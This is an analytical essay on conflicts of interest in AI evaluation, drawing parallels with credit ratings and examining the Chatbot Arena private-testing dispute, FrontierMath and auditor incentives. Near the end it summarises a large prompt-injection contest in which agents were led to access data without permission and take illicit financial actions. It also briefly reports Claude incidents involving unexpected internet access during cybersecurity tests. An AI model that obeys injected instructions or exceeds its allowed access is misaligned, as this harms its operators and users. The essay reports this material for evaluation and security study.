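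This seems to contradict Lizzeri's finding that competition can lead certifiers to disclose everything, but the two models differ in who controls publication. Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a disclosure rule, and buyers can see which sellers took the test. In the credit ratings model, the client sees the grade before deciding whether to buy it. A second evaluation platform would therefore help readers most if developers couldn't choose which platform's results to release.

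### When reputation restrains a rater

Bolton and colleagues assume that an issuer pays only if it publishes the grade, which they say was the usual practice. A rater that gives a bad grade therefore earns nothing from it. If the rater gives a good grade to a bond that its analysis says is bad, it collects the fee but risks its reputation. The expected cost is

chance the analysis is right × chance a bad bond defaults × value of the rater's reputation

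Suppose the fee is $1 million, the analysis is right 90% of the time, a bad bond defaults 10% of the time, and the rater's reputation is worth $20 million. Inflating the grade costs the rater $1.8 million on average, more than the fee, so the rater is honest. If an economic boom cuts the default rate to 5%, the cost falls to $0.9 million, and the rater inflates. Booms also bring in more investors who trust ratings, which makes a good grade more valuable to issuers and lets the rater charge more for it. In the model, raters also inflate more for clients who return often or bring large deals.

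A good reputation can even make a rater less honest. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that reputation keeps a rater honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the rater is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. Bolton and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which a rater builds trust with accurate grades and then exploits that trust for profit. An evaluation company that earned most of its money from frontier developers would be at greater risk of this than one that mainly tested ordinary business software, because the second company would have more to lose from a dishonest verdict on a frontier model.

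Changing when the client pays solves part of the problem. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay them upfront, whatever grade they gave. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate grades, but issuers can still shop for the best one, so they would also require automatic disclosure of every grade an issuer requests. They warn that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into getting the grade right.

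### What happened when S&P changed who paid

Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974 and then switched too. This difference in timing makes it possible to measure the effect of who pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out explanations that would have affected both agencies, such as a change in the economy.

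Before S&P switched, its grades were lower than Moody's, but they then rose to match them. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The effect was modest, cutting the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its grades only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because S&P could expect a higher fee or the bond was of lower quality.

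Higher grades aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the same period and reaches a more favourable conclusion. It argues that a contract between rater and issuer should improve the flow of private information. After the agencies began charging issuers, their grades became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that charged investors. Their more optimistic grades also predicted higher future profits, so some of the optimism was justified.

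Both studies could be right, since private information might have improved the grades overall while S&P was still too generous to its most lucrative clients. The evidence from lower-quality bonds doesn't settle the matter, because private information would probably reveal most about those bonds. The link with expected fees is harder to explain without bias. In AI, outsiders learn so little without a developer's help that the information that comes with a contract may matter even more than it did for bonds. If so, a ban on payments from developers would have to be paired with another way for auditors to get access.

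Charging readers instead of developers would not remove bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the positions investor clients already held biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Likewise, an AI evaluator paid by large companies might hesitate to condemn a model those companies had already built into their products.

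### Where the comparison with bonds fails

Thousands of companies issue bonds, so a rating agency can usually lose any one of them without much harm, but an auditor of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one testing company served all three developers. The market for complex mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis is a closer parallel. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample of subprime mortgage deals in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. The S&P study covers ordinary corporate bonds, so it may understate what happens when an evaluator depends on a few clients.

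Frontier developers also deal with the same auditors repeatedly. Paying upfront removes an auditor's reason to inflate a single grade, but the auditor still wants next year's contract and access to the next model. An auditor that loses a developer can't test its unreleased models, whereas a rating agency that loses a client can still read the company's published accounts.

The greatest difference between bond ratings and AI safety evaluations is that a bond default is obvious, because the borrower misses a payment, and investors can then check whether the rating was sound. AI safety has no comparable event. Investigators might never trace a cyberattack to the model that assisted it, and there is no agreed measure of the risk to check an evaluation against. Reputation therefore restrains AI evaluators less than it restrains bond raters.

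Few auditors can test frontier models, which helps readers of their reports by limiting a developer's ability to shop for a lenient auditor. But the developer can still shop among tests or versions of a model. Having so few auditors also makes each relationship between an auditor and a developer matter more, so inflated results may be a bigger danger than shopping.

### Paying auditors when nobody can judge their work

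A public funder that pays for audits in the developer's place can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one, just as the audit's readers can't. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants to encourage good auditing under these conditions. Audits are compulsory. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in high-quality tools, which catch 60% of unsafe companies, or to do low-quality work that catches none. AI companies see which kind of auditor they face and then decide whether to develop their models safely.

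High-quality work loses an auditor 1 unit per company, while low-quality work breaks even. Suppose that companies behave safely if they face a high-quality auditor and unsafely otherwise. With a payment of 1.2, the auditor's profit under each scheme would be:

| How the government pays | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
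| 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor, reclaimed if it missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment doesn't change auditors' incentives, because low-quality work is still 1 unit more profitable. The bounty fails because companies behave safely in front of a high-quality auditor, who then catches nobody and earns no bounty. Auditors learn to stop investing in quality, and companies return to unsafe behaviour. Only the last scheme makes high-quality work the better choice. Bova et al. call it a Vigilant Incentive, because it pays auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour and the government has to watch for cases they missed. The payment must be larger than the 1-unit profit advantage of low-quality work. Adding a bounty to this scheme weakens it.

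The scheme works less well if companies are unsafe whoever audits them. Even a high-quality auditor then misses many of them and risks losing its payment, so low-quality work is again more profitable. The market can therefore be slow to move away from unsafe companies and low-quality audits. If the risks are low, the scheme can slow development for little benefit. It also needs a government that can discover what an auditor missed, which is hard when nobody agrees on what counts as a failure. Bova et al. assume 50 AI companies and find that the benefits weaken with around 10, which is still more than there are at the frontier.

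The result matters less for ordinary bug bounties, because a flaw in a released model is still there when a skilled tester arrives, and a bounty can pay the tester to find it. Bounties are a poor way to fund auditors whose main value is that their presence makes developers behave better, because those auditors then have fewer problems to find and be paid for.

### How an owner can steer its readers

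Economists say an intermediary is steering customers when it directs them towards the products that earn it the most rather than products that suit them better. An evaluation platform's owner could steer customers through its choice of tests, the weight it gives each test, or the models it recommends.

Suppose 1,000 buyers consult a site about two models. Model A is better for 400 of them and model B for the other 600. An independent site earns $10 per buyer from either developer, so honest advice earns it $10,000. If it recommends A to everyone and 200 buyers notice and leave, it earns only $8,000, so it stays honest. If A's developer owns the site and earns $100 from each buyer who chooses A, honest advice brings in $40,000, while recommending A to everyone brings in $80,000 even after the same 200 buyers leave. The owner would gain from recommending A to everyone unless at least 600 buyers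 left.

An independent site can also profit from steering buyers. If A's developer paid it $20 per buyer and B's paid $10, the site would earn $14,000 from honest advice and $16,000 from steering. Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien analysed this trade-off in 2011 and showed that an intermediary may accept fewer visitors to earn more from each. Ownership strengthens the incentive because the owner keeps the whole profit from a sale, while an independent site gets only a fee.

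Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor showed in a 2019 model that biased advice can help or harm customers, depending on how sellers make money. If offering a better deal also raises a seller's earnings from each customer, the favoured seller has reason to offer a better deal than its rival, and customers can end up better off. If sellers gain at customers' expense, for instance by raising prices, the favoured seller offers a worse deal. Safety probably fits mostly into the second case, because safeguards cost money and sometimes annoy paying users, and many of the people they protect aren't customers. A developer that knew its own platform would give it a good safety grade would have less reason to pay for safeguards.

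### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid around $15 billion in cash for 49% of Scale AI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale mainly supplies the labelled data that developers use to train models, but it also publishes rankings of AI models. The stake carried no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on AI.

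Some of Scale's other customers were Meta's rivals. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) describes concern that Meta could see their development work, and cites a Reuters report that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Nolan (2025) writes in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* that Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly looking to distance themselves from Scale.

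OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first said the company would keep working with Scale. Two days after that report, OpenAI confirmed that it had been winding down the work for six to 12 months. Newsio's *Scale AI not winding down following Meta deal* (2025) adds that OpenAI denied that the Meta deal had influenced its decision and said it wanted suppliers that had kept pace with innovation. Google declined to comment. OpenAI's departure is therefore weak evidence that customers were reacting to Scale's new owner, and the reports about Google are stronger evidence.

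Scale replied that nothing had changed for its customers. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Meta had no "preferential access" and that Scale would support it like any other customer, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Outsiders can't easily check such a promise. Google could have reason to leave without believing that Scale had leaked anything, since it could buy data elsewhere and a leak might be very damaging.

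The rivals reportedly feared exposing their secrets, and they could act on that fear because they would have borne the loss themselves. Developers would presumably be even more cautious about handing over an unreleased model than about sharing training data. Readers of a biased safety report, however, usually get no warning of the bias.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for a test and receive part of it in return. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

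Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted Epoch should have been more open. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and supported Epoch's decision to hold some back as an independent check. The released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap between this score and OpenAI's own doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

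OpenAI could have benefited without training on a single problem. A developer that sees the questions learns which skills raise its score and can concentrate on those. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats FrontierMath as a case of a sponsor who may learn how a benchmark works before its competitors do. Sponsorship of this kind differs from a fee that any developer can pay on the same terms. A sponsor could avoid most of the problem by paying for the questions without seeing them. Readers can also make some allowance for a sponsor they know about, but in FrontierMath's first weeks they didn't know that OpenAI was one.

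### Who has bought red-teaming companies

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software automatically attacks AI applications to find weaknesses. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its product for companies that run AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported 130,000 monthly active developers and customers at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies.

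Both companies promised to keep developing the free, open-source version. Webster and D'Angelo added that it would keep supporting models from many providers. These promises are easier to check than Scale's because anyone can read the code and compare how it treats models from OpenAI and its rivals. Users can also keep using an old version if a new one seems unfair, and they run the tests themselves, so OpenAI can't withhold their results.

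OpenAI would still decide which attacks the team works on next. It might neglect a weakness that is especially common in its own models, and a missing test is much harder to notice than a biased one. The purchase also leaves one fewer independent company that could grow into an auditor of OpenAI.

Six months later Beacon, an investor in ordinary software, bought another red-teaming company, Haize Labs, and will use its testing at 45 software companies, according to *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026). An owner that uses AI models has better reasons than a developer to want their faults found. But it has little reason to publish those faults, so the public may learn no more from Haize Labs than if a developer had bought it.

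### A simulation of a captured evaluator

These cases can't show what the scores would have been if someone else had owned the evaluator. Dave and colleagues tried to answer that kind of question with a simulation. Over 40 monthly rounds, language models played the strategy teams of six AI developers, along with funders and a regulator, while consumers followed simple rules. The study focused on the gap between a model's published score and how well it satisfied the consumers whose needs most closely matched the test.

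In one experiment, the evaluator became a company that earned money from the developers it tested. Developers could pay to submit up to 10 attempts per round, and the evaluator published the best one. Those that paid also got early information about how new tests would be scored, and some had money from a parent company to spend on attempts. Because the evaluator never altered a score, the experiment resembles ratings shopping, where developers pick the best of several results, more than ratings inflation, where the evaluator raises the scores itself.

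Dave and colleagues ran the simulation with and without this paid arrangement for each of two seeds, numbers that fix chance events such as safety incidents. The arrangement widened the gap by 0.011 with one seed and 0.008 with the other, while published scores were typically around 0.7. Average spending on safety fell slightly with both seeds.

They conclude that two seeds "give a direction and not a magnitude". Even the direction is uncertain on this evidence alone, because both results would be positive a quarter of the time if the arrangement had no effect. Runs that share a seed can still differ, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently. On a similar measure, the gap ranged from −0.009 to 0.073 across three ordinary runs with different seeds. The better reason to believe the direction is the mathematical fact that the best of several noisy attempts is, on average,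 higher than a single one.

The size of the effect also depends on settings that Dave and colleagues chose. They made the early information accurate enough for its effect to stand out from chance variation, and they removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which gave the extra attempts their greatest influence. The market became less concentrated in the two runs with language models and more concentrated in 30 pairs of runs where simple rules made the decisions, but neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance. The simulation also leaves out competing evaluators and any loss of reputation, so it can't show whether either would keep a paid evaluator honest.

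## The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, researchers accused Chatbot Arena, the comparison site now called Arena, of letting some developers make several attempts and publish only the best, as the simulated developers did. The dispute concerned private testing, which means trying a model on a platform before release without publishing its score. It is the best-documented case of alleged reporting bias in AI evaluation.

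### From votes to scores

Arena calls each comparison between two unnamed models a battle. A visitor can vote for either model or for a tie, and the names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote doesn't count if the visitor already knows the names.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry method, which infers a rating for each model from the pattern of wins and losses. If two models have ratings R1 and R2, then

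chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400))

A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of its battles, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. Arena's software calculates the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. Suppose model A wins 64% of its battles against B, and B wins 64% against C. The formula then puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of their battles, even if Arena has never paired the two.

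Such predictions depend on voters asking similar kinds of questions throughout and on each model's votes being a fair sample of its performance. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 6 points.

### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that this confused users, who didn't find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from its public release.

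Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to rank the public version too. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected of developers, and that Arena would update the rules.

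More votes would not have solved this problem. The score may have been an accurate rating of the customised model, but readers took it for a rating of the model they could use.

### Counting the private variants

Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which drew on 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that developers could enter several variants of an unreleased model under codenames, see the scores privately, and release only the variant that did best.

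Arena left private battles out of the data it published, so the researchers had to find the variants themselves. Between January and March 2025, they used software to take part in 5,864 battles and ask the anonymous models who they were. This had little effect on the ranking because Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity. The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta in Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. They found no private variants from academic labs.

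These numbers are estimates because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that OpenAI had trained them, and the researchers had to reassign those by hand. Other companies also build on Meta's Llama models, and their models might call themselves Llama. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on four answers or fewer. But Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta with testing before the release, and it didn't include the 27 variants in its long list of alleged errors in the study.

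The two sides disagreed more about whether the arrangement was fair. Singh and colleagues described an undisclosed practice that benefited a handful of developers. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It said any developer could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger companies entered more because they built more models. Arena also said that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, a Canadian developer whose research lab led the study, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

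Arena's reply partly supports the critics, though. Arena promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version didn't. Cohere's models had been ranked on the site for about a year before it entered any private variants, which it did in early 2025 as experiments for the study. Some developers probably knew about private testing when others didn't, but there is no evidence that Arena refused anyone or altered a score.

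### Luck and real improvement

Suppose a developer enters 50 identical copies of a model. They have the same true rating, but different voters judge them, so their scores differ by chance. On average, the best of the 50 scores will be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points if the standard error is 5 points. A model with an 11-point rating advantage is expected to win 51.6% of its battles, compared with 50% between equally rated models.

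Arena reported almost the same figure from its own analysis, a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but they assumed a slightly larger standard error, 6.3 points, and used an approximation that overstates the gain when there are only 50 variants. Multiplying their standard error by the exact factor, 2.25, gives 14 points, so the two sides nearly agree about the effect of luck.

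They disagree about what happens when the variants differ in quality. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 5. The winner will usually be both better than average and lucky. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Variants tested | Points from luck, identical variants | Points from luck, differing variants | Real advantage over the average variant |
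|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| 27 | 10 | 2 | 39 |
| 50 | 11 | 3 | 44 |

Luck matters less when the variants differ in quality, because a mediocre variant would need a very large error in its score to win. Nearly all of the winner's lead then reflects a real difference in quality.

Singh and colleagues had included a simulation that, by Arena's account, showed a gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. Arena also accused them of confusing luck with real differences between models, and argued that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Singh and colleagues' revised paper puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points, which would require the variants' true ratings to have a standard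 deviation of roughly 25 points. Outsiders can't check whether real variants differ that much, because nobody has published the private scores.

The researchers also ran two small experiments on Arena. In one, they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that reads images, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so Arena was right about the noise. But this kind of noise is why developers gain from publishing only their best score, and a developer that saw both scores could still publish the higher one.

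In the other experiment, two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. A gap of 38 points would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100, so voters probably did like one version more than the other. But a single pair can't show how much Meta's 27 variants differed.

### What fresh votes can't repair

Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck that got a variant chosen, though how quickly depends on what it does with the old votes. After a developer releases the winning variant, new visitors' votes reflect its true rating on average, because that luck doesn't affect them. If Arena counted only these votes, the 11-point excess would disappear. If it combined them with the original 3,000 votes, 3,000 new votes would halve the excess and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1 point.

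Fresh votes don't remove the real advantage of releasing the best of several variants, and they shouldn't for someone choosing between released models, because the variant that voters preferred is the one the buyer can use. The ranking is less reliable as a comparison of developers. Suppose developer A's variants average 1,200 points and developer B's average 1,210, both with a standard deviation of 20. If A releases the best of 20 variants and B releases the only one it entered, A's model will have a true rating of about 1,236, and its higher rank will be correct. But it would be wrong to conclude that A generally builds better models.

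The real advantage also applies only with Arena's voters. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison noted that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A developer that tests enough variants can find the style voters like best without making its model any more accurate.

Willison was disappointed by Arena's first response to the study: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." This didn't address the complaint that developers could choose which score was published. Willison wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. This would distinguish a developer whose variants all scored well from one that got a single high score in 27 attempts.

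Fresh votes all concern the released variant, so no number of them can reveal the scores of the discarded variants. The reporting bias therefore remains even when the released variant's score is exactly right. Readers also don't know which developers tested privately or how often.

Other rankings can at least give reason to question Arena's. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, had become "a bit suspicious" of Arena, according to The Decoder. He suggested looking at OpenRouter, a service that gives companies access to many models and ranks them by use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Arena at the time but first on OpenRouter that month. The difference doesn't prove that either ranking was wrong, because companies consider price as well as quality, and one large customer can change OpenRouter's order.

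### Unequal votes and data

Battles also give developers examples of what real users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every question Arena sends the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample.

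The researchers reported 8.8% for fully open-source models and, separately, 29.7% for open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena objected to the 8.8%, saying the researchers had left out open-weight models, and gave its own count of 40.9% for open models. The researchers' two figures add up to 38.5%, close to Arena's, so this disagreement seems to have been mostly about labels.

Arena also showed some models much more often than others. Google's and OpenAI's most frequently shown models each appeared in about 34% of sampled battles on their peak days, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka's. These peaks are exaggerated because each is the highest of many noisy daily figures, and they come from samples of 100 to 152 battles, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

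Arena answered that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. LMArena, as the site was then called, also published a policy in May 2025 that made a new model five times as likely to appear as an ordinary one until it had 3,000 votes. A developer could therefore collect more prompts by entering more variants. In the researchers' test, Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

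To test whether this data was useful, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o choosing the better answer.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
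|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. If human voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the judge, the gain would have been worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, but the experiment didn't test whether they would. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a static test judged by an AI instead of human voters, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. The conference version of the paper specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard.

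The researchers had some reason to expect the gain to carry over to Arena. ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's rankings, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's questions. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can help a model answer similar questions, but it doesn't measure how much such data raised any developer's Arena ranking.

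The last complaint was about retired models. Arena listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, which they called silent retirement. Counting both official and silent retirements, Arena had retired about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The difference between open and proprietary models is real but fairly small. Arena didn't dispute the count of 205 and promised to mark retired models clearly.

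Retiring models can distort a ranking because visitors' questions change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that is especially good at Russian but was retired in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on English. In a simulation with four models, the researchers showed that removing one model before the questions changed could reorder the whole ranking. They didn't show how much this had affected Chatbot Arena's actual ranking.

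### Interests on both sides

Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. The study discloses this and explains that it grew out of Cohere's experience on the site. In November 2024 Cohere asked Arena why one of its models was appearing in so few battles, and learned in those discussions that some developers were testing multiple variants. The Decoder noted that practices favouring larger American companies may hurt Cohere. Other authors came from universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which also has models in the ranking.

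Arena was defending its reputation for neutrality, and it has since begun selling evaluations to the developers it ranks. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the argument about luck, so readers can judge it without weighing either side's interests. Those interests matter more in judging claims about the private scores, which only Arena and the developers have seen.

### How Arena changed its rules

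LMArena's May 2025 policy allowed every developer to test multiple variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the ranking, so that outsiders could reproduce it.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records later changes. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appeared often, to reduce the distortion in scores. This also widened the margins of error and produced more ties, but didn't change how much data each developer received. In September Arena extended the warning to any model that a developer had tested anonymously and then released, and renamed the warning "preliminary".

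Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, contains the clearest response to the Llama 4 episode. It requires a developer that wants a ranking before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop the test and will publish the score.

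Arena's policy in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still contains these rules. The table compares the policy with what the researchers had asked for.

| Request by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | The developer receives the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Disclose how many variants each developer tested | No requirement |
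| Limit the number of variants | No fixed limit, only the site's capacity |
| Set clear rules for retiring models | A public list of retired models, but Arena keeps broad discretion |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances for public models, with exceptions for accuracy and user experience |

Some safeguards have become weaker or vaguer. The warning on a score now lasts until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena doesn't specify how many. Arena used to aim for about 3,000 votes before listing a public model, though it could stop earlier if the result was clear. The minimum is now 1,000 for both public and private tests, although Arena says it typically collects more. At 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 25 points too high until fresh votes corrected it.

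Arena has also dropped its promise to release every vote. It now says it releases "a fraction of the data", but maintains that anyone can audit the ranking using the public data. Unreleased models can take part in up to 80% of battles, and Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models. Readers still can't find out how many variants the developer of a top-scoring model tested.

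## How safety findings differ from capability rankings

The dispute over private testing concerned which chatbots people prefer, but developers can also make several attempts at a safety test. If passing requires 100 test conversations without dangerous behaviour, a model that behaves dangerously in 1% of conversations will pass 37% of the time. A developer that privately enters three equally dangerous variants has a 75% chance that at least one passes. On Chatbot Arena, new votes can correct a lucky score after release. A lucky safety pass is harder to correct, because most users of the released variant will never see the dangerous behaviour, and some of those who do will have been trying to cause it.

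### What a developer can gain

A capability ranking always has a winner, so at least one developer wants it published. Suppose a developer gains 30 from placing first among three models, gains 5 from placing second, and loses 10 from placing last. If each place is equally likely, it gains about 8 on average by entering. But if a developer gains nothing from a clean safety result and loses 20 from a bad one, no developer gains by taking a safety test, however safe its model is. A clean result is worth something when buyers or regulators ask for evidence of safety, but a developer still has less to gain from a safety test than from a ranking it might win.

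Developers run most of the safety tests whose results they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, and they also funded some of the outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers largely control what evaluators test and what the public learns, because they hold the data, logs and model access that evaluators need.

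### How little a clean result proves

Capability tests usually measure things that happen often. If a model solves half of 300 coding tasks, its true success rate is probably within 6 percentage points of that score, which is precise enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one. Severe safety failures are rare, so 300 trials reveal much less about them.

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they can't rule out a rate just under that.

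| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses and one that fails once in 10,000 will probably both get a clean result in a small test, although the first fails ten times as often. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean trials. A report that testers found no failures therefore means little without the number of trials. A platform owner who wants to please developers can also run fewer trials to make failures less likely to appear, without hiding any results.

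Some serious failures are far rarer than this. After finding four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its Claude models, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. Anthropic's *alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts. A tester who read 300 transcripts at random would have had about one chance in 400,000 of finding any of the four.

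But all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. A tester who knew to look there would have needed far fewer transcripts, so where to test can matter more than the number of trials. The search also covered only incidents that left signs of internet access.

Random trials also understate the danger from a determined attacker, who keeps trying whatever seems most promising. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes software that combines parts of known attacks in many ways. The group looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimates how much an attacker using its software would need to spend.

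### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

*Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports on what was then the largest public red-teaming competition. Contestants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios using prompt injection, which means slipping an agent instructions that its operator never intended it to follow. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules, for example by accessing data without permission or taking illicit financial actions.

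That is about one success in 30 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. The researchers then turned the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. A score of 29 out of 30 would be good on a capability test, but an agent that resists 29 out of 30 attacks offers little protection against someone who can try 100 times.

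Robustness had only a limited correlation with a model's size, its capability or the computing power it used to answer. Buyers therefore can't assume the model at the top of a capability ranking is the hardest to subvert.

According to Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, the contest ran on Gray Swan Arena, a red-teaming site separate from the Arena that ranks chatbots. The paper's abstract mentions no sponsor and gives totals for all the agents rather than results for named models. Such totals show that agents in general are vulnerable, but they don't help a buyer choose one. They also harm each developer less than a named failure would, so a platform owner might recruit developers more easily by promising to publish only totals. But then no developer could win customers by being safer than its rivals.

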